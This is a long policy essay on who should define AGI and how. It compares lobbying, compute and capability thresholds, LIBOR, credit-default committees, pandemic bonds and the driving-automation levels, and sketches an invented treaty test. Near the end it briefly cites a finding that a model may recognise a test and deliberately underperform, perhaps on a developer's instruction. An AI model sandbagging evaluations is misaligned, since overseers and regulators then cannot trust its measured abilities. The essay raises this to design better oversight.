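The clearest documented case of lobbying over a legal category is OpenAI's effort to influence the EU's AI Act. In 2022, while officials were drafting the Act, OpenAI sent them a paper arguing that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways. *Time* obtained the paper and reported on it in June 2023. High-risk systems face some of the Act's strictest rules, so OpenAI had a direct interest in how its model was classified. The Parliament's draft that month did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. OpenAI may have influenced that choice, but other companies and some governments also objected to the stricter approach. There was also a reasonable argument for regulating the use of a model separately from the model itself.

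American companies have also offered lawmakers whole bills. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. He objects mostly to what the government could do under the law, rather than to which models it would cover. A developer can accept a broad definition if the law has few consequences for the companies it covers.

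Campaigners for stricter rules also lobby. In September 2026 a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (an advocacy group), Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked the Senate to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards, and to make independent audits compulsory (ARI, 2026). The Center for AI Safety helped write both the 2025 definition of AGI and the Remote Labor Index, so it would gain influence if lawmakers adopted measures like its own. Its conflict of interest is much smaller than a developer's, because its income does not depend on selling the models that the law would cover.

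### Compute or capability

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that people can check whether a model meets it. A developer can estimate the training compute before training starts, and a regulator can compare the developer's final figure with records of chips and electricity. Two honest engineers will usually get similar answers. Nobody can measure a model's abilities until at least part of the training is over, so a law that has to apply from the start of training needs something like a compute threshold.

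Compute thresholds become outdated in two ways. As chips get cheaper, more ordinary models exceed the thresholds, and their developers face duties meant for the leading companies. Better training methods also let smaller models do what once required a very large one. If developers needed half as much computing each year to reach the same ability, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take 5 × 10^25 next year, half of California's threshold, and about 6 × 10^24 in four years, which is below the EU's.

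No single threshold can correct both errors. Raising it to exempt ordinary models also exempts more of the small, dangerous ones, and lowering it to cover those also covers many harmless products.

Capability definitions are closer to what lawmakers worry about. They can cover a small model that is good at designing weapons and leave out a huge one that only forecasts the weather. But a regulator must choose the tasks, a test harness and a pass mark, and the developer may want a low score. A model that refuses dangerous requests during a test may still be able to carry them out if somebody removes its safeguards.

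These problems are easier to manage when the definition names a particular ability. Experts can test whether a model can break into a well-protected computer, and OpenAI changed Astra's release because of a finding about this ability. Establishing that a model "exceeds human cognition" would be much harder, because experts would first have to agree on which kinds of thinking count and how to combine the results.

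The EU's combination of a compute threshold and evidence about abilities is therefore better than either method alone. The threshold gives developers and officials an early signal that is easy to obtain, and the Commission can use the evidence to exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. This also means that a public body decides, but the Commission relies on developers for most of the figures, and the scientific panel cannot warn about a small model it does not know about.

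## How other fields settle definitions that move money

The European Commission depends on AI developers for figures about their own models. Finance had a similar arrangement for decades, with banks supplying the numbers behind an interest rate that affected their own profits. Bond traders, insurers and carmakers have also had to agree on when something has happened that changes who pays or which rules apply.

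### LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was an estimate of what large banks would pay to borrow from each other. A company might borrow at three-month dollar LIBOR plus 0.2 percentage points, so its interest bill rose and fell with the rate. Contracts worth an estimated $400 trillion once referred to LIBOR, according to the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024).

The British Bankers' Association, the banks' trade body, published the definition of Libor and chose which banks would supply the figures. From 1998 it asked each bank for the rate at which the bank "could borrow funds, were it to do so", just before 11 a.m., so each answer was a judgement about a hypothetical loan. Sixteen banks answered for the dollar rate, which was the average of the middle eight figures.

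Dropping the highest and lowest rates did not stop a single bank from moving the average. Suppose the banks submit 16 rates from 5.00 to 5.15 percent, each a hundredth of a point apart. The middle eight average 5.075 percent. If the bank that would have submitted 5.04 submits 5.20 instead, the calculation discards that figure, but another bank's 5.12 moves into the middle group and the average rises to 5.085. On contracts covering $10 billion for three months, that hundredth of a point is worth $250,000.

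Barclays' traders knew each day how much a movement of that size would earn or cost them, according to the *Final Notice* (2012) issued to the bank by the FSA, then Britain's financial regulator. They asked the colleagues who submitted the rates for figures that would help them. Mortgage Solutions (2012) reports at least 173 such requests about the dollar rate between January 2005 and May 2009, 11 of them based on messages from traders outside the bank.

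During the financial crisis, the publication of every bank's submission gave Barclays a second motive to submit dishonest figures, although it should have discouraged them. Journalists asked whether Barclays' high figures meant that it was short of money, so managers told staff to lower them.

Barclays, the first of several banks to settle, paid the FSA £59.5 million. Professional Adviser's *'Done…for you big boy'* reports that it paid US regulators another £230 million. By then LIBOR had a deeper problem, which the FCA, the FSA's successor, acknowledged in 2017. Banks made so few loans of this kind that they had little evidence for their estimates. The last LIBOR rates ended on 30 September 2024. The main replacements, SONIA for sterling and SOFR for dollars, don't need estimates because they are calculated from actual overnight transactions. But SOFR uses loans secured on US government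 debt, so it does not rise as LIBOR did when lenders lose confidence in banks.

The profit standard reportedly added to the OpenAI–Microsoft contract shares LIBOR's weakness, because interested parties would again be answering a hypothetical question. LIBOR's remedy, which was to use actual transactions, is harder to copy because lenders make overnight loans every working day, but there would be only one first AGI. The closest equivalent would be a record of the work customers had paid a system to do, which might take years to build up after the system became able to do it.

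### The Determinations Committees

A credit default swap works much like insurance on a debt. The seller pays the buyer if a borrower suffers a "credit event", such as bankruptcy or a forced restructuring of its debts. Before 2009 the two sides of each contract had to agree that an event had happened, and one dispute could hold up payments along a chain of traders. Five regional Determinations Committees now decide this for everyone who uses the standard contract. They apply definitions published by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body.

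Most voting members are banks that deal in these swaps. *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (DC Administration Services, 2026) lists eight dealers, including Barclays and Goldman Sachs, and three investment firms, Citadel, Elliott and PIMCO, on the committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Two clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers, take part without a vote. The committee needs 80 percent of the votes, or nine of the 11 members, to decide whether a credit event has occurred. If neither side reaches that figure, the question goes to three independent experts. ISDA (2012) described the high threshold as a safeguard against control by either buyers or sellers.

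One complaint is that members may "vote their book", choosing the answer that pays them. In 2014 the committee had to decide whether Argentina had defaulted. A yes vote would trigger payments of up to $532 million to buyers of protection, including Elliott. According to a Bloomberg News report in the NZ Herald, Elliott's representative asked to sit out the vote, but the rules did not allow it, and Elliott joined a unanimous yes vote. People at member firms said that conflicts arose on almost every vote, and that if everyone with a conflict withdrew, there might be nobody left to decide.

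ISDA's *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), a review by the law firm Linklaters, found that most regulators it interviewed were mainly concerned about conflicts of interest. It also found broad agreement that the committees usually reached the right answer, although nine of the organisations it consulted were members. The committees answered about 57 percent of 142 questions within 30 days. Musk's litigation against OpenAI, by comparison, lasted more than two years.

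A recent case shows why the threshold matters. In November 2025 all 11 members agreed that Ardagh, a packaging group, had undergone a credit event by 12 November, when its debt restructuring took effect. They disagreed about whether the event had already occurred by 7 October, when enough bondholders had accepted the terms but the deal was still conditional. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* (2025) records four votes that it had and seven that it had not, with all three investment firms voting that it had not.

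Three senior barristers then reviewed the question and unanimously agreed with the four, according to South Square's *External Review Panel Confirms Restructuring Credit Event for Ardagh Packaging Finance Plc*. The decision affected contracts worth more than $3.5 billion, according to *Important Guidance on Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions* (2025) by the law firm Jones Day, which like South Square represented the winning side. A simple majority vote would have produced the opposite result. The split does not prove that the seven voted in their own financial interest, because the legal point was new. But the rule sent a hard question to people with no financial stake in the answer.

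In July 2025 the credit derivatives industry gave control of the rules to a separate governance committee, which may not take part in decisions about credit events (O'Malia, 2025, *Strengthening DC Governance*). That October the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2025) voted to look for an administrator, on the understanding that market participants would generally stop making those decisions. ISDA (2026) announced in June that S&P Global had won the job. S&P Global has a seat on the governance committee, though the committee kept firms like S&P Global out of the group that drafted the selection criteria.

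Even before these reforms, the committees were more open than the expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in 2025, because outsiders could read the rules and see how each member voted. But two of their advantages would be hard to reproduce for AGI. A bank that sells protection on one borrower buys it on another, so over many decisions it gains from rules that treat both sides fairly. Northlight and Harbour, the invented developer and licensee, would face the AGI question only once. The committees also work from public information, whereas much of the evidence about an AI system belongs to its developer. Private loans are already causing the same difficulty in credit markets. In February 2026 the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) discussed letting members read confidential debt documents under non-disclosure agreements, but worried that members would then know more than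 other traders.

### Catastrophe and pandemic bonds

Investors in a catastrophe bond earn high interest because they may lose their money. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of their investment goes to the insurer or government that the bond protects. Early contracts could be vague about what they covered. Reuters reports that a reinsurer and its bondholders had a five-year legal fight after a hurricane in 2008, and that these bonds have since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place.

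Such a trigger is quick to check and hard to dispute, but it may not match the loss. Suppose a bond pays an insurer $100 million if the wind at a certain airport reaches 200 kilometres an hour. If a storm passes 40 kilometres away and floods thousands of insured homes, but the airport records only 170, the insurer gets nothing. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk, and many still prefer bonds that pay according to their actual losses, even though those losses take longer to establish.

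The World Bank's pandemic bonds had the same problem on a larger scale. The bank had struggled to raise money quickly during the 2014 Ebola outbreak, so it set up a fund for poor countries and in 2017 issued $320 million of bonds to support it. Ziady's *These bonds were supposed to help fight diseases like coronavirus* reported that the riskier of the two bonds paid investors nearly 13 percent a year. AIR Worldwide, a disaster-modeling company, calculated whether an outbreak met the conditions for a payout. Independent Australia's *Pandemic bonds squander global health funds for COVID-19* says the company had also designed them.

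The World Bank's pandemic bonds would pay out only if an outbreak met seven conditions, according to Meenan in *The future of pandemic financing*. One concerned how fast cases were growing in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank. By 22 March 2020 the World Health Organization had counted 292,142 cases of Covid-19 in 187 countries and territories, but the bonds had not paid out. Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond* reported on 14 April that the outbreak had not passed the growth test. Three days later AIR found that it had met every condition, and the World Bank set aside $195.84 million for 64 countries. The last of the money reached them by 30 September, nine months after the official start of the outbreak.

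The trigger was slow partly because it used reported cases, which can stay flat during a fast-growing epidemic if a country has few testing kits. When the outbreak met the conditions, the world's poorest countries accounted for only 0.62 percent of reported cases, according to Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds*. The World Bank's own evaluators called the funding "small and not rapid" in *The World Bank’s Early Support to Addressing COVID-19*. Meenan points out in the fund's defence that it paid out more than it had received in public money.

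GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* argues that earthquake bonds for Mexico and Peru had worked much better than the pandemic bond. Instruments can record an earthquake's strength within minutes, while a case count depends on the health system the money is supposed to help. AGI is probably more like a pandemic in this respect. Satya Nadella's standard of 10 percent economic growth would rely on official statistics, which are hard for one company to manipulate but would arrive long after the systems that caused the growth. Compute thresholds give an early figure, but it may have little to do with what a model can do.

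### Driving levels and Tesla

Google DeepMind's 2023 paper on levels of AGI cited the levels of driving automation as a precedent. SAE International, an association of engineers, first published the driving levels in 2014.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest of the driving |
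| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road at all times |
| 3 | Drives itself in limited conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in limited conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing, in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

The US road safety regulator adopted SAE's levels of driving automation in 2016, and California's rules for autonomous vehicles begin at Level 3. A car's level depends on who is responsible for watching the road, regardless of how well the car drives. A Level 2 car that travels 10,000 kilometres without a mistake is still Level 2 if its maker requires the driver to supervise it. SAE does not certify cars, so manufacturers decide which level their own systems have reached.

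Tesla used that freedom in 2020, when it told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that its feature for driving on city streets was Level 2, which kept the feature outside the state's rules for autonomous vehicles. It sold the same feature in a package called "Full Self-Driving Capability", and its advertising described trips that needed no action from the person in the driver's seat.

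The DMV brought a case over Tesla's advertising. Administrative law judge Juliet Cox found that Tesla had "misrepresented the level of automation currently available", according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Faces 30-Day Sales Risk Over Autopilot Misleading Ads*. The ruling described the name "Autopilot" as part of "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026).

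Cox proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The DMV adopted her findings in December 2025 but gave Tesla 60 days to change its marketing before any suspension. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept its licences, as the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms. The company had already changed its use of "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise.

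Tesla gave customers and officials different impressions despite SAE's levels, but the levels made the difference easy to see. No regulator requires OpenAI to state whether it has built AGI, so there is no official answer to compare with Greg Brockman's talk of "the AGI era". A consumer protection agency that objected to "AGI" in an advertisement would first have to show what customers thought the term meant. It could much more easily challenge a specific promise, such as a claim that a system can prepare a company's accounts without supervision.

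### What an observable trigger has to track

When one drug company buys another, it may promise an extra payment if the US Food and Drug Administration approves an experimental drug by a certain date. Reuters cites this as an example of a trigger that nobody can dispute. The trigger also works because the buyer cannot sell the drug in the United States without approval, so the payment comes due when the purchase becomes more valuable, whereas no comparable event occurs when a developer builds AGI.

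Northlight and Harbour could still tie the licence to something observable. Suppose Harbour sells bookkeeping software, and its licence ends when a Northlight system completes half the projects in the Remote Labor Index, the benchmark of freelance work. A new system passes because it excels at video and 3D design, though it still makes serious accounting mistakes. Both companies accept the score, but Harbour has lost its supply of new models because of progress in work it does not do. It will look for a way to reopen the contract, perhaps by disputing the test harness. If the system had instead mastered accounting and failed at video, the licence would have continued and Northlight would have complained.

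An observable trigger prevents disputes only if it tracks what the parties care about. Harbour wants a reliable supply of models, and Northlight wants a price that reflects the models' value. The two companies could write both into a contract as dates and payments, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in April 2026. A government worried about attacks on power stations needs pre-release test results showing whether a model can carry one out.

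## What a multi-party or public definition could look like

Most leading AI models are sold in many countries, so a government that wants a definition to hold beyond its borders needs other governments to accept the wording. Governments have agreed on a definition of a broader term, "AI system". The same approach could help with AGI, although AGI is much harder to define.

### The OECD's definition of an "AI system"

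The OECD is an organisation of 38 countries, most of them rich democracies. In May 2019 its members adopted a set of principles for AI, which included a definition of an AI system, and asked for a report on the principles within five years. After chatbots and image generators became popular, the members decided to update the definition without waiting for the rest of the report. They approved the new wording in November 2023. The OECD explained each change.

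| 2019 wording | 2023 wording | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | A chatbot picks up some of its goals from training, without anyone programming them |
| No mention of input | The system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Data and rules, from people or machines, shape what a system does |
| "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | The same list with "content" added | The definition should clearly cover systems that produce text, images or video |
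| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Virtual environments are real too |
| Systems vary in autonomy | Systems vary in autonomy and in "adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems, such as voice recognition, keep adjusting to their users |

The members also wanted wording that the European Union and Japan could share. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD expected the EU to use the definition. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, both from 2024, contain almost the same words. The UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023) cited the OECD for a definition.

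Agreement was easier because the definition sets no level of ability. A spam filter and GPT-6 Astra both count as AI systems, and few products are hard to classify. The EU's strictest duties depend on narrower categories, so governments could agree on the basic term without deciding which companies would face those duties. A definition of AGI has to separate the best systems from slightly weaker ones, and any threshold would help or hurt some company.

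Two features of the OECD's approach would still be useful. The OECD kept its definition short and put the technical detail in a separate memorandum, which it published four months later (OECD, 2024). It also defined an AI system only for the purposes of its own recommendation. A treaty could likewise define AGI only for its own purposes, and researchers could still use the term as they liked.

### Bodies that could define AGI

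An international definition of AGI already exists. ISO and the IEC, the two main international standards organisations, have a joint committee on AI in which each participating country's standards body has one vote. Companies take part through the national delegations, which often include their employees. The committee's 2022 standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, defines AGI as a system that handles a broad range of tasks with satisfactory performance. A note adds that people often use the term in a stronger sense, for systems that can do every task a human can. GPT-4 arguably met the main definition but fell far short of the stronger one. The standard has no test for "satisfactory", and OpenAI, Microsoft and American legislators have all used their own definitions instead. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them.

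The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region, including two each from the United States and China. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 to three-year terms. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), they serve as individuals and have promised not to take instructions from governments or anyone else. The report lists members' countries but not their employers. Some members, including Joëlle Barral (Google DeepMind) and Silvio Savarese (Salesforce), have worked for large technology companies. The panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

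The panel assesses evidence and is not allowed to prescribe policy or deal with military AI. Its preliminary report calls AI "a moving target" and mentions AGI as one meaning people have given the term. The report is mainly about general-purpose AI, which it defines as AI that can perform, or adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. A full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), and the panel can issue shorter briefs at any time. It could propose a definition of AGI in either, but only governments could give that definition legal force.

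The International AI Safety Report is a similar survey of the evidence, with closer ties to one government. Britain commissioned it, and its secretariat is inside the UK's AI Security Institute, according to the research group IISD. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), drew on more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full control of the content. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) in *International AI safety report 2026*. The 2025 edition warned readers not to confuse general-purpose AI with AGI, which it said had no universal definition.

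One group of experts wrote about AGI for the UN at the request of the Council of Presidents. dw2 (2025) explains in *Governance of the transition to AGI* that the council consists of former presidents of the General Assembly, so it has influence but no power to make rules. Jerome Glenn, head of the think tank The Millennium Project, chaired the expert group, whose members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) lists the group's requests: a special session of the General Assembly, a global observatory, a system for certifying safe AGI, and work towards a UN convention and agency.

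The experts' report defines AGI inconsistently. The summary defines it as equalling or surpassing human intelligence in "diverse" cognitive tasks, according to a Portuguese translation, *Governança da Transição para a Inteligência Artificial Geral* (The Millennium Project, 2025). The main text uses "most" instead of "diverse", according to a Dutch translation (The Millennium Project, 2025). A system that equals people at 40 out of 100 varied tasks would be AGI by the summary's definition but not by the main text's. The difference is harmless in an appeal for attention, but a certification agency would have to know which systems needed a certificate. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), an update for the same council, divides AGI into three stages and uses the "diverse" wording for the first, "early AGI".

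National institutes have more practical experience of testing models. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science department, according to its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits it with keeping Britain informed about American and Chinese developers' progress, but describes its position as delicate while calls for regulation grow. A research institute can ask a company for early access as a favour, but the company might be less willing to help if the institute could delay its products.

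The institute may soon help to write international rules. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly
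- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The proposal does not define AGI or set any threshold. Its main principle, that humans must always keep control of AI, applies to every system, so it needs no definition of AGI. But Burnham named recursive self-improvement as a dangerous tipping point. To act on that, the compact would have to state how much of a new model's development AI must do before it counts as recursive self-improvement. The institute has promised to publish details of new standards, which could include a threshold, before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

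### An illustrative clause

The clause below is an invented example of what such bodies could write. Suppose twenty countries sign a treaty requiring developers to submit any AGI to outside safety tests before releasing it.

| Part of the clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Abilities covered | AGI is a system that does desk work at least as well as experienced staff in eight of ten named fields and is not very weak in the other two |
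| Tests | Testers set 100 new, secret tasks in each field, each about a day's work. Judges compare the results with a professional's without knowing which is which. The system must do at least as well on 50 tasks in eight fields, and on 30 in the other two |
| Conditions | The system takes the tests twice, once with a standard harness and once with the developer's own, and with its safety refusals switched off. The better set of results counts |
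| Close results | If a score that decides the outcome is within 5 points of the pass mark, testers add 300 tasks. If the combined score is within 2.5 points, the panel decides whether the field counts |
| Deciding panel | Governments, science academies and consumer and labour groups choose three members each. The panel can open a case itself. Developers give evidence but have no vote |
| Conflicts of interest | Members may own no shares in an AI developer and take no pay from one for three years before they serve or two years after. A substitute replaces anyone with a conflict |
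| Vote | Six of the nine members must agree, and the panel publishes its reasons |
| Appeal | The developer or any member country may appeal within 30 days. Three reviewers can correct errors and return the case to the panel |
| Review date | The countries revise the clause every two years. New wording applies only to systems tested afterwards |
| Consequence | Outside experts have 90 days to test the system's safety, and the developer may not release it until they finish |

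Several of these terms address weaknesses in earlier arrangements. Unlike the OpenAI–Microsoft panel of 2025, this panel can act before a developer declares AGI. Substitutes avoid the kind of conflict of interest that arose over Argentina's default. The minimum of 30 tasks rules out a system that performs very well in nine fields but very poorly in the tenth.

Now suppose that Northlight, the invented developer, submits a new system.

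| Field | Standard harness | Northlight's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 85 | 91 |
| Customer support | 70 | 74 |
| Accounting | 68 | 72 |
| Law | 61 | 66 |
| Reading medical records | 60 | 63 |
| Scientific research | 55 | 62 |
| Lesson planning | 58 | 59 |
| Engineering design | 47 | 51 |
| Project management | 38 | 42 |
| Video and graphics | 24 | 37 |

The system passes in only seven fields with the standard harness and is too weak in video and graphics. With Northlight's harness, it passes in eight, and neither of the other two scores is below 30. The better results count because the treaty covers what the system can do when customers use it. The case therefore depends on the score of 51 in engineering design.

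That score is too close to 50 percent to be conclusive. A system with exactly a 50 percent chance of success on each task would average 50 out of 100, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5 tasks. It could easily score 46 one week and 54 the next. The testers therefore set 300 more tasks, because with 400 the standard deviation is 10 tasks, or only 2.5 percentage points. Northlight's system succeeds on 147 of the new tasks, for a total of 198 out of 400, or 49.5 percent.

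The panel now has to use its judgement. It votes six to three that engineering design counts and the system is AGI. Northlight appeals after discovering that 12 of the engineering tasks had appeared on a public website, where the system could have seen them during training. The system had succeeded on all 12, and without them its score is 186 out of 388, or 47.9 percent. The reviewers send the case back to the panel, where one member changes sides. The vote is now five to four, one short of the six required, so the system is not AGI and Northlight may release it.

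The system did not change between the two votes. No clause can prevent cases like this, but here everyone can see that the dispute is about a gap of 2.1 points in one field.

The example also suggests that this treaty should require five votes rather than six, because a false alarm would delay Northlight by only 90 days. If the same finding ended Harbour's licence, a mistake in either direction would cost one of the companies money, and requiring six or seven votes would be easier to defend.

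### Practical objections

Northlight's case would take 16 weeks if the first tests took six weeks, the extra tasks three, and the votes and appeal seven. By comparison, Sam Altman said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 was approaching AGI, and Astra launched less than ten weeks later. International bodies usually take longer than 16 weeks to agree on wording, and a new ISO standard typically takes about three years.

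But the wording and the tests can change at different speeds. Countries could keep a definition for years while testers write new tasks every month, and developers could submit a system during their own safety checks. The UN panel also shows that an international group can work quickly when it only has to assess evidence. It produced its preliminary report within three months of its first meeting, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online.

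Rivalry between states is a harder problem. According to the United Nations report, 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15 percent is in China. A definition that both countries rejected would have little effect on the developers most likely to build AGI. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both countries. According to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, Burnham's plan has to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies on a very tight timetable. The United States would be especially reluctant to let foreigners delay an American company's product.

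Countries might agree on tests even if they cannot agree on what should follow from the results. The OECD's definition spread partly because each government could decide which rules to attach to it. Similarly, the United States, China and the EU could accept the same test results while one used them to block a release, another to require a report and the third only to inform its officials. Smaller countries could also apply the definition to any product sold in their territory, as the EU does. Neither approach would cover a system that a company or an army keeps for its own use.

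Any panel would also depend on developers for access. The United Nations report finds that government experts mostly see the test data developers choose to share, and that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It adds that a model may recognise a test and deliberately do worse, on its own or because someone told it to. Northlight would have a motive to tell its model to do this, since a low score would help it avoid a delay.

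Burnham has asked companies to be open and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations, but they can decline the offer. A treaty could make access a condition of sale, require developers to hand over internal test results, and penalize them for submitting a deliberately weakened system. It would also need to fund testers. The 1,300 tasks in Northlight's case would take professionals about 1,300 days, which at $600 a day comes to $780,000, not counting the judges' pay. Governments can afford that. Britain's latest budget added £500 million to a package that includes testing advanced models, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

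Large firms could still capture the process without controlling any votes. Standards committees meet for years, and a company with thousands of engineers can send experts to every meeting, while a small charity or a poor country may be unable to send any. Private companies produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025, according to the United Nations report, so many of the people who best understand these systems have worked for a developer. The treaty's three-year rule would exclude many of them.

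The treaty can let those people testify and answer questions while others vote, and it can pay the travel and research costs of members without company backing. There are still few independent experts. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and served on the group that wrote about AGI for the Council of Presidents. He is well qualified for all three, but if the same few scientists advise every body, their agreement is weaker evidence of a consensus than it seems.

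## Arguments for and against taking the definition away from developers

Defining AGI through a treaty with its own panel, secret tests and paid professionals would take a lot of effort. Whether that effort is justified depends on what goes wrong when developers define AGI themselves, and on whether anyone else would define it better.

### Judging one's own case

The oldest argument for independence is that nobody should be the judge in their own case. Orth (2023) finds this rule in the Corpus Juris Civilis, a compilation of Roman law. Applied to AGI, the argument rests on three premises: the developer gains or loses by the answer, its interest could affect the answer, and somebody with less at stake can decide instead. The OpenAI–Microsoft contract is good evidence for the first premise, and OpenAI's decision to hold back its paper on levels of AI supports the second.

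When Jensen Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so, while the head of a cryptocurrency company called Huang the "most credible referee" (Fortune, 2026). Huang knows the industry well, but he is not an independent judge, because Nvidia made the chips that trained Astra.

The third premise is open to more doubt. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the rule "a misleading half-truth", because public law often makes officials the judges of their own powers. Legislators, for example, vote on their own pay. Bayer (2007), in *The Rule of Necessity*, describes an exception that allows judges to hear a case when almost every other judge would have the same interest in it. Requiring impartiality can also exclude experts, since people with no stake in a subject often know little about it.

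Developers can't claim this exception. University researchers and government testers care about their reputations and funding, but few of them would gain billions of dollars if a system counted as AGI. However, the Roman rule is about judging, and companies often write the terms of their own contracts. If Northlight, the invented developer, wrote the definition and a neutral panel applied it, nobody would be judging their own case. The argument therefore supports having outsiders apply the definition more strongly than it supports having them write it.

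Independent critics can be inconsistent too. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus called Huang's post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester replies that critics keep changing the standard. Marcus had helped write the 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but he judged the claims about Astra by the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, some of which almost no human could do. He made that bet before the definition came out, so he did not invent a harder test for Astra. But he had endorsed two standards and chose the one that made his case easier. If everyone involved had agreed on one standard before the system existed, they would have less room to pick the one that suits them.

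### People who never signed

A finding of AGI can also affect people who have no part in the contract. KIRO 7's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) reports that 29 companies have used the language of AGI in filings with the US financial regulator since 2023. Investors read those filings. In *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, the AI researcher and investor Andrew Ng writes that hype about AGI has led high-school students to avoid some subjects, and chief executives to plan around abilities he does not expect AI to have within a year or two. These are his impressions, and AI has improved so quickly that some of the executives may be right.

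Being affected by a contract doesn't give people a right to set its terms. A town may suffer when two companies end a supply agreement and a factory closes, but its residents don't get a vote on the agreement. People have a stronger claim to a say when a contract exposes them to danger. If a developer's safety duties ended once its own board declared that it had achieved AGI, the board would be deciding how much risk other people had to bear.

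Companies can reply that two firms may define a contract term as they please. Willison quotes a 2023 joke by the columnist Matt Levine, in which OpenAI builds a superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return and says "bye". The investors wail but have no legal recourse, because they agreed to those terms.

This reply is convincing as long as the term stays inside the contract. Suppose Northlight and its licensee, Harbour, replaced "AGI" with "Event X" throughout the contract and kept the same definition. Their rights would not change, and outsiders would have little reason to object. But in a press release, Northlight would want to say it had achieved AGI rather than Event X, because the public already associates "AGI" with something momentous. Its freedom to write contracts does not entitle it to mislead people who understand the term differently.

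### Moving targets and shared meanings

Ng worries mainly that a company can reach AGI by lowering the standard. In *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*, he compares this with claiming to have built a self-aware robot. If researchers define a robot as self-aware when it recognises itself in a mirror, they can build one fairly easily. Someone did so about ten years before he wrote, and many news outlets reported that the robot was self-aware. Readers who did not know the narrow definition would have thought the robot had something like a human sense of self.

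Ng, who then believed AGI was decades away, expected similar confusion over AI. But companies can set themselves demanding targets. OpenAI wrote its own charter, and Google DeepMind's researchers placed the charter's definition well above many other ideas of AGI. Even a demanding definition can cause confusion if the public understands the term differently from the company. Executives can create that misunderstanding by changing a definition or, as Huang and Greg Brockman did, by giving none. Independent authors can also set a low bar, so Ng's warning is a better argument for fixed, published wording than for any particular author. He grants that a careful definition with wide support could help the field.

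The judge-designed test he has since proposed would last several days. A system might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. It would pass if it did the work as well as a skilled person. One trial would be weak evidence of generality. A system that could do 60 percent of such jobs would have a 60 percent chance of passing if the judge picked one at random, but only about an 8 percent chance if it had to pass at five jobs picked the same way.

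Other researchers want a shared meaning so that people can compare companies' claims. Jiaxuan You, who was organising a workshop on AGI, told Fortune (2024) that the research community needed to agree on "some sort of classifications". Fortune (2026) reported in March that some critics think companies like the term because its vagueness makes it easy to build hype.

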